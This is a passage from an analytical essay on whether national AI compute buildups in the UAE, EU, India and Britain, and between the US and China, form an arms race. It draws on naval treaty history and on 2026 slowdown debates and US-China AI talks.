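The partnership has also made the country's data centres a target. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which stands near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' sources say officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites, put some underground and defend them against missiles and drones. These risks suggest that the UAE did not buy compute mainly to be safe from its neighbours.

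Economic return explains more of these purchases. Oil revenue won't last forever, and a country with cheap energy can sell computing instead. Abu Dhabi's funds also own parts of the companies that will rent the capacity. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. But the Gulf states may not make money from selling computing. UA.News notes that profits will depend on how fully customers use the servers and on the price of electricity.

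The desire for rank clearly plays a part too. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, described the campus as larger than Monaco and as "something that no one has the audacity to dream of". He also wants the UAE to help other countries build their own sovereign AI, which would bring it influence as well as sales. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, describe the UAE and Saudi Arabia as each seeking the upper hand in the region. However, Al Olama's boast about size could also be marketing, since a company that needed customers for a very large data centre would make the same boast.

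A desire for independence better explains the European programme. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including some EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration never enforced it, but Europeans had learned that Washington could divide the EU's single market by deciding who got chips. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactories in Paris in February, after Trump had presented Stargate at the White House, and told her audience that the AI race was far from over. The EU had already decided in 2024 to build smaller "AI factories" around its public supercomputers, so these events probably expanded an existing plan.

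India's programme looks most like ordinary industrial policy. The government subsidises the use of chips it doesn't own, paying up to 40 per cent of the cost when a researcher or start-up rents them. This brings the average price below a dollar an hour. Sarvam AI, a start-up, got the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips to train a model for Indian languages. India has a serious military rivalry with China, but a government preparing for that contest would probably not give start-ups first use of scarce chips.

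Britain comes closest to being a case in which an argument changed a budget. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, including the Edinburgh supercomputer. In January 2025 it accepted an adviser's plan to expand public AI compute twentyfold by 2030, and that June it revived the Edinburgh project. Over those ten months the government had adopted a theory of growth in which compute was essential infrastructure, while Britain had acquired no new enemy. But the government had also changed its borrowing rules in October 2024 to leave more room for investment, so it might have restored the money without the theory.

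### Did the sellers create the demand?

Jensen Huang had been promoting sovereign AI for about three years when, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. In February 2024 he told Al Olama at a summit in Dubai that every country needed to produce its own intelligence, because a nation's data contained its culture and history. The pitch was skilful because a government that can rent all the computing it needs from Amazon has no reason to buy chips unless it thinks that owning them matters.

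The order of events doesn't show that Huang created the demand. The UAE appointed an AI minister in 2017, and its institutes were training large language models before his speech in Dubai. An Indian government think tank proposed a national computing service for AI in 2018, five years before he discussed AI with Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Before he toured London, Paris and Berlin in June 2025, Britain had adopted its twentyfold target and the EU had announced its gigafactories. He stood beside Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, on the day Starmer promised the £1 billion, but the money was for a plan that was already five months old.

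In each case, though, contact with sellers came before the largest commitment. In *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (WAM, 2026), an OpenAI manager says the company's executives began talking to Emirati officials in 2023 about whether there would be enough chips and energy. The two sides announced Stargate UAE in 2025. OpenAI may have convinced the officials that they needed far more compute, or it may have approached them because their rich government already wanted to buy. The American government was selling too, since its policy by 2025 was to have the world run on American technology.

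Nvidia's sales figures suggest that patriotism explains only part of the demand. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue from sovereign AI more than tripled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) shows that sales to all data-centre customers other than the largest cloud companies also nearly tripled, rising by 195 per cent over the year. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia may count many sovereign projects in that second group, and it decides which projects are sovereign. Even so, specialist cloud companies and manufacturers increased their purchases at roughly the same rate without any appeal to national culture.

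### Owning chips under American rules

A government that buys advanced chips doesn't fully control them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on renting chips to Chinese companies that covers data centres anywhere in the world (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a gigafactory's capacity.

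National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also require American authorisation for chips already installed abroad, if their owner later starts renting them to such a company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that this applies to data centres in allied countries too, and that suppliers must assume a data centre serves such companies if it won't provide information on its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever their customers are, unless they have American headquarters.

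A European gigafactory would therefore give only some kinds of independence. If an American cloud company cut off a European ministry, the ministry could move its work to the gigafactory. If Washington stopped chip exports, the installed chips would keep working for some years while becoming outdated. The EU would have time to find another supplier, which may well be worth €20 billion. But it couldn't rent a large part of the gigafactory to a Chinese company without Washington's permission.

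### Who can copy an innovation?

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who wrote *The Algorithms of August*, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how widely a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much the adopting organisation has to change. He called this adoption-capacity theory.

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
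|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Almost everyone adopts it | Flexible organisations adopt it, even poor ones |
| **Expensive** | Rich states adopt it | Very few adopt it, and the leader stays ahead for a long time |

Money here means the price of each unit, which is lower if civilian industry already makes something similar. Horowitz judged an organisation's ability to change by how broadly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. Older organisations tend to have more people who can block a reform.

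Aircraft carriers are his example of an innovation that demands a lot of both. A navy that buys one also needs pilots, deck crews, escorts and officers who accept that the battleship no longer matters most. Brazil, the first South American country to buy dreadnoughts, bought a second-hand British carrier in 1956. Its navy and air force then quarrelled over who should fly from it, and for decades the air force flew the aeroplanes while the navy was allowed only helicopters. Brazil could do little of what the American navy did with its carriers.

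Compute is in one respect much easier to copy, because civilian companies make and install the chips, and a state that can't afford to buy them can rent them. If financial cost were the only constraint, Horowitz's theory would predict that compute spreads widely, as it has. Electricity, talent and the ability to use compute well are harder to acquire.

The UAE is well placed to meet the campus's large demand for electricity. The National calculates that the first gigawatt, running at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and that the full campus would use the equivalent of a quarter of current national consumption. State-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, and they are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to deliver a gigawatt around the clock from 2027. American developers,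 by contrast, can wait years for a grid connection. But dispersing the campus will require a separate connection, backup supply and cooling for each site, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

The UAE has more trouble finding talent and putting the computing power to use, because it has only about 11 million people. Al Otaiba says the campus could serve half of the world's population, so it will need foreign customers, and it relies on foreign partners for much of the expertise. At home, the state oil company ADNOC expects AI to cut some planning from months to hours, which would be the sort of reorganisation Horowitz had in mind. India has the opposite problem, with millions of software engineers but fewer chips than a single gigafactory would hold. Britain has excellent researchers but some of the most expensive industrial electricity in the developed world.

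Horowitz's theory is better at explaining which states can copy an innovation than which ones will want to. It also suggests that a state that can't adopt an innovation might ally itself with one that has, which fairly describes Emirati policy.

### An arms race, a hedge or an industrial policy?

The EU's buildup does not meet the test of mutual response. Its gigafactories were partly a response to Stargate, but no American company or official is known to have built more because of them. The US government has responded to foreign data centres with export rules and sales campaigns, neither of which adds to its own stock of chips.

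The UAE and Saudi Arabia are the best candidates for an arms race in computing power, since they are neighbours and rivals with similar resources. They announced their projects within days of each other in May 2025, but this is weak evidence of a race because Trump was visiting both countries that week. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, so for a time Washington limited how fast both could expand. The two countries compete mainly for investors, customers and engineers, which is a commercial rivalry even if each also wants to be the more important country. The biggest known change to the Emirati plan came after Iran's attacks, and it altered where the chips would go more than how many the UAE would buy.

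Europe's programme is best described as a hedge against American suppliers, combined with industrial policy. India's and Britain's are mainly industrial policy. The UAE's is industrial policy too, but it is also a bet on one ally and strongly motivated by status. An arms race could still develop in the Gulf if Saudi Arabia raised its targets because of the Emirati campus and the UAE responded by raising its own.

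## When does a narrative produce a race, and when does it fail?

In 1912 Germany had as many admirers of sea power as ever, but most of its new military spending went to the army. India and Britain have both accepted that compute matters, but neither has entered an arms race over it. An arms race evidently requires other conditions besides a government's belief in a narrative about power.

### What starts a race and what stops it

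A government has most reason to hurry if it expects only one winner, and can wait if it expects the runner-up to get nearly as much. A race also requires a capable rival that the government can name, because ministers can easily postpone spending that isn't aimed at a specific opponent.

A narrative can produce an arms race only if officials can count the resource and buy it within a few years. Churchill could promise 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany because anyone could look up how many each side had, whereas nobody could have checked a similar promise about scientific talent.

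Organised groups that profit from the build-up matter because they keep asking for it after the first alarm has passed. They need a treasury with money to spend, or investors willing to lend it. A race also requires the rival to respond. The rival may share the theory of power, as British and German admirals did, or it may simply see the build-up as hostile, as Argentina saw Brazil's.

A race can stop when a state finds a cheaper way to counter a weapon than matching it, such as using decoys. Distillation similarly reduces the need for Chinese AI companies to match their American rivals, which have far more chips. A race can also end when one side runs out of money, as Brazil did. A rival with a different view of where power lies may never join in, and Chinese officials who compare AI to electricity may have less reason to race than Americans who expect a single winner. Rivals can also agree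 to stop, but each must be able to check that the other has stopped.

### Scoring the cases

The table scores eight cases. A question mark means that the entry is doubtful.

| Case | One winner expected | Capable rival named | Easy to count and buy | Groups gain | Money available | Rival shares the theory or feels threatened | Arms race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **British and German battleships, 1900–12** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
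| **South American dreadnoughts, 1907–14** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **American, British and Japanese battleships, 1919–21** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes |
| **British and German bombers, 1934–39** | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | No? | No? |
| **American and German atomic bombs, 1942–45** | Yes | Yes | No | No? | No? | No | No |
| **American and Soviet missiles, 1957–72** | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
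| **Star Wars, 1983–91** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes? | No | No |
| **American and Chinese compute for advanced AI, to 2026** | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | No? |

Some of the doubtful entries could easily be scored the other way. The United States could buy missiles quickly in 1960 but could not count the Soviet ones until it had satellites. Britain was responding to German bombers, while Germany was mostly preparing for a war on the continent. In the AI case, China has reacted much more clearly to American export controls than to American data centres. Military AI would score higher in the last two columns, since Chinese and American planners watch each other's weapons.

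Every case has a named rival, so that condition can't explain why only some became races. The expectation of a single winner can't explain it either, because it was present in the two clear failures and absent in South America. The rival's response matches the outcome in every row, but this is nearly true by definition.

The most informative condition is whether officials can count the resource and buy it quickly. This condition held in all the clear races and in neither of the clear failures. It isn't sufficient, though, because chips are easy to count and buy, yet the evidence for a compute race is still weak.

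Five clear outcomes can't prove much. A condition assigned by coin toss would match all five 1 time in 32, and with six such conditions, the chance that at least one matches all five is about 17 per cent. The true chance of a false match is higher, because the conditions were drawn from reading about the same cases they are meant to explain. All three clear races also involved battleships, so we can't tell from the table whether the pattern holds for anything governments can count or only for battleships.

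### How the Washington treaty stopped the battleships

Naval officers still believed in Mahan's ideas in 1921. The United States was building the ten battleships and six battlecruisers that Congress had approved in 1916, Japan planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain had ordered four battlecruisers larger than any warship afloat. But Britain was in debt from the war, many in Congress wanted to cut the navy, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy.

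In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each country should scrap. The ships, many still under construction, came to almost 1.9 million tons. The treaty that five powers signed in February 1922 allowed America and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five powers agreed not to build any more of these ships for ten years.

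A follower of Mahan could accept this because, in his theory, command of the sea depends on relative strength. If every navy shrinks in proportion, their relative strength stays the same and they all save money. The treaty therefore didn't require anyone to stop believing in battleships.

The negotiators still had to settle the proportions. Japanese planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's to win. If Japan had 70 per cent of America's tonnage, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as large as Japan's. At 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large, which by the planners' reckoning was enough to win. Hughes insisted on 60, and American codebreakers had read telegrams showing that Tokyo would accept it. In return, America and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines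 and Hong Kong. An American fleet would therefore have to fight far from a good dockyard, which partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, also judged that his country would lose any building race with America, which was much richer.

The treaty had no inspectors, but it listed by name the ships each navy could keep and defined how to measure tonnage. A navy had to make a discarded ship unfit for combat within six months and finish scrapping it within eighteen. It also had to tell the others when it started a replacement and how large the ship would be. Cheating on the number of battleships would have been very difficult, because only a few shipyards could build them and each ship took about three years.

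The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers until a further treaty in 1930. Japan and Italy built some that were heavier than they admitted, and foreigners could hardly tell by looking at them. Japanese officers resented the 60 per cent ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, having held back battleship building for almost fifteen years while these navies all kept planning for a decisive battle.

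Compute seems well suited to a similar treaty because very few companies can make advanced chips and satellites can photograph the largest data centres. But AI would keep improving even if a treaty froze the number of chips. If better algorithms tripled each chip's productivity every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the same chips would do 27 times as much work after three years. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve so much in the long run that people could build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

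Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, since the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions and to train the next model. It is not yet clear that any method can show this, or that either government would accept enough monitoring. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an online essay, collects methods of checking that one country could use alone and methods that need the other's cooperation. The 1922 treaty needed hardly any cooperation beyond an exchange of letters about ships that were visible from the shore.

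### The campaign to slow down

Until 2026, most of the people who wanted a slower race were outside the companies competing in it. That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers included Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper had shown how reliably compute improves language models, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

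The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They didn't deny that there was a race or ask anyone to slow down immediately. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge. If each researcher privately wants to go slower but thinks the others don't, a public list of names can correct the mistake. This is easier within an industry than between governments, because Chinese officials learn little about the White House from the opinions of OpenAI's staff.

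On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the leading labs should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

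But Amodei had kept much of the race narrative. He still warned that if companies like his didn't build the technology, authoritarian powers might end up with it. He had raised his estimate of the danger of going too fast, so he now wanted America to lead at a lower speed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why factories, energy and allies would no longer matter. He also sees a contradiction in assuming that America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

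Trump rejected slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Auditors may make the companies more careful, but the commitments don't limit how fast they improve their models or how many chips they buy.

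### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term.

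The American aims were modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November by Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, but he expected them to keep competing. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

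Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own and that a human should always take part in the decision. China's state news agency was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as saying Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

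The agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither side can easily check whether the other is complying, because a foreign government can't tell whether an officer weighed a target for an hour or approved a machine's suggestion in two seconds. Even if both sides kept the agreement, it wouldn't reduce the number of chips or weapons either builds.

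On the day of the meeting, the two leaders gave the other countries at the summit no sign of a common policy. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. Xi had said in July that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". He was offering help to developing countries, so his talk of cooperation was also a way to win China friends and users.

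The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the newspaper that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. That seems right. By late November the two governments had found ways to reduce the risk of accidents or misunderstandings, but they had not publicly discussed any limit on what either would build. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

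### Did the words change conduct?

Anthropic made the clearest change. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security, and that more than a hundred other employees were making the same move. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

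A delay is better evidence than an essay because it can cost the company sales, and Anthropic had been on the stock market for only eleven days. Still, six weeks is a short delay, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments were continuing and would recover some of the lost time. If a competitor uses those weeks to get ahead, the world's best model may arrive no later than it would have without the delay.

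Amodei also proposed a law that would bind his competitors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main parts, which include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a new generation of models took six months to develop, adding two or three months would cut the pace by a quarter to a third, or by less if companies found other useful work to do while they waited. The law wouldn't necessarily reduce the build-up of compute, though, since nothing on the list limits how many chips a company can own.

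In the proposal, Amodei wrote that a complete pause was infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and because he believed it was possible to build AI safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong about that, it matters much less which country builds AI first.

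The American public would probably tolerate a slower pace. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC that josefely cites, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. But the president's position has barely moved. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So far the new narrative has changed one company's schedule and what several others say they want, but not the policy of the government that would have to enforce a slower pace.

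### What if China really is racing?

The danger in slowing down is that China might not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. The essay compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Besides distilling American models, they copy methods that have already succeeded and sometimes buy similar training data. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs lose some of the benefit of following them.

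This changes the earlier calculation for safety tests, in which a month's delay cut America's lead by a month. If Chinese labs learn from the delayed models, they also have to wait an extra month for each one. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the true gap between the two countries, and possibly widen it.

Limits on compute or on automated research would reduce America's lead more. If each doubling of its compute advantage adds about three months to its lead, halving American compute would cut the lead roughly in half. ChinaTalk argues that America would probably stay ahead and could regulate without waiting for an agreement. This argument would be weaker if Chinese spies could copy unreleased models, because delaying their release would then not keep them from China.

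A country that slows down also has to notice in time if its rival doesn't. Suppose America leads by seven months, cuts its pace in half and takes six months to find out what China is doing. If China has kept to its old pace, America still leads by four months. If China has secretly doubled its pace, China is now two months ahead, whereas America would still have led by one month had it not slowed down. So the slowdown is fairly safe if China keeps its old pace, but if China doubles it, America has to find out within about four and a half months to keep its lead.

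A secret doubling seems unlikely while China is short of chips and relies on American models, but the calculation shows why it is risky to deny that a race could happen. A government that doubts China is racing now can slow down and keep watching China's data centres, whereas one convinced that China will never race has no reason to pay for that monitoring.

Denial can also weaken the industry a country would need to rearm, as Britain's experience between the wars suggests. From 1919 until 1932, its armed forces planned on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. This was reasonable for most of that time, but the arms industry shrank, and Britain could not rearm quickly once Hitler was in power. America would have less of this problem in AI because companies would keep building data centres for their customers during a slowdown.

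An agreement, if they could get one, would protect both sides better than watching alone. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants America to obtain a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's progress. Japan's behaviour partly supports him. Japan accepted an inferior place in 1922, when the alternative was a race it couldn't afford, and renounced the agreement twelve years later. But a threat can also provoke the race it is meant to prevent. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, describes an escalation in which harsher American controls leave China with few options and lead it to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

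Some cooperation would make sense whether or not China is racing. No government gains if its rival loses control of an AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries knew they were in an arms race at the time.
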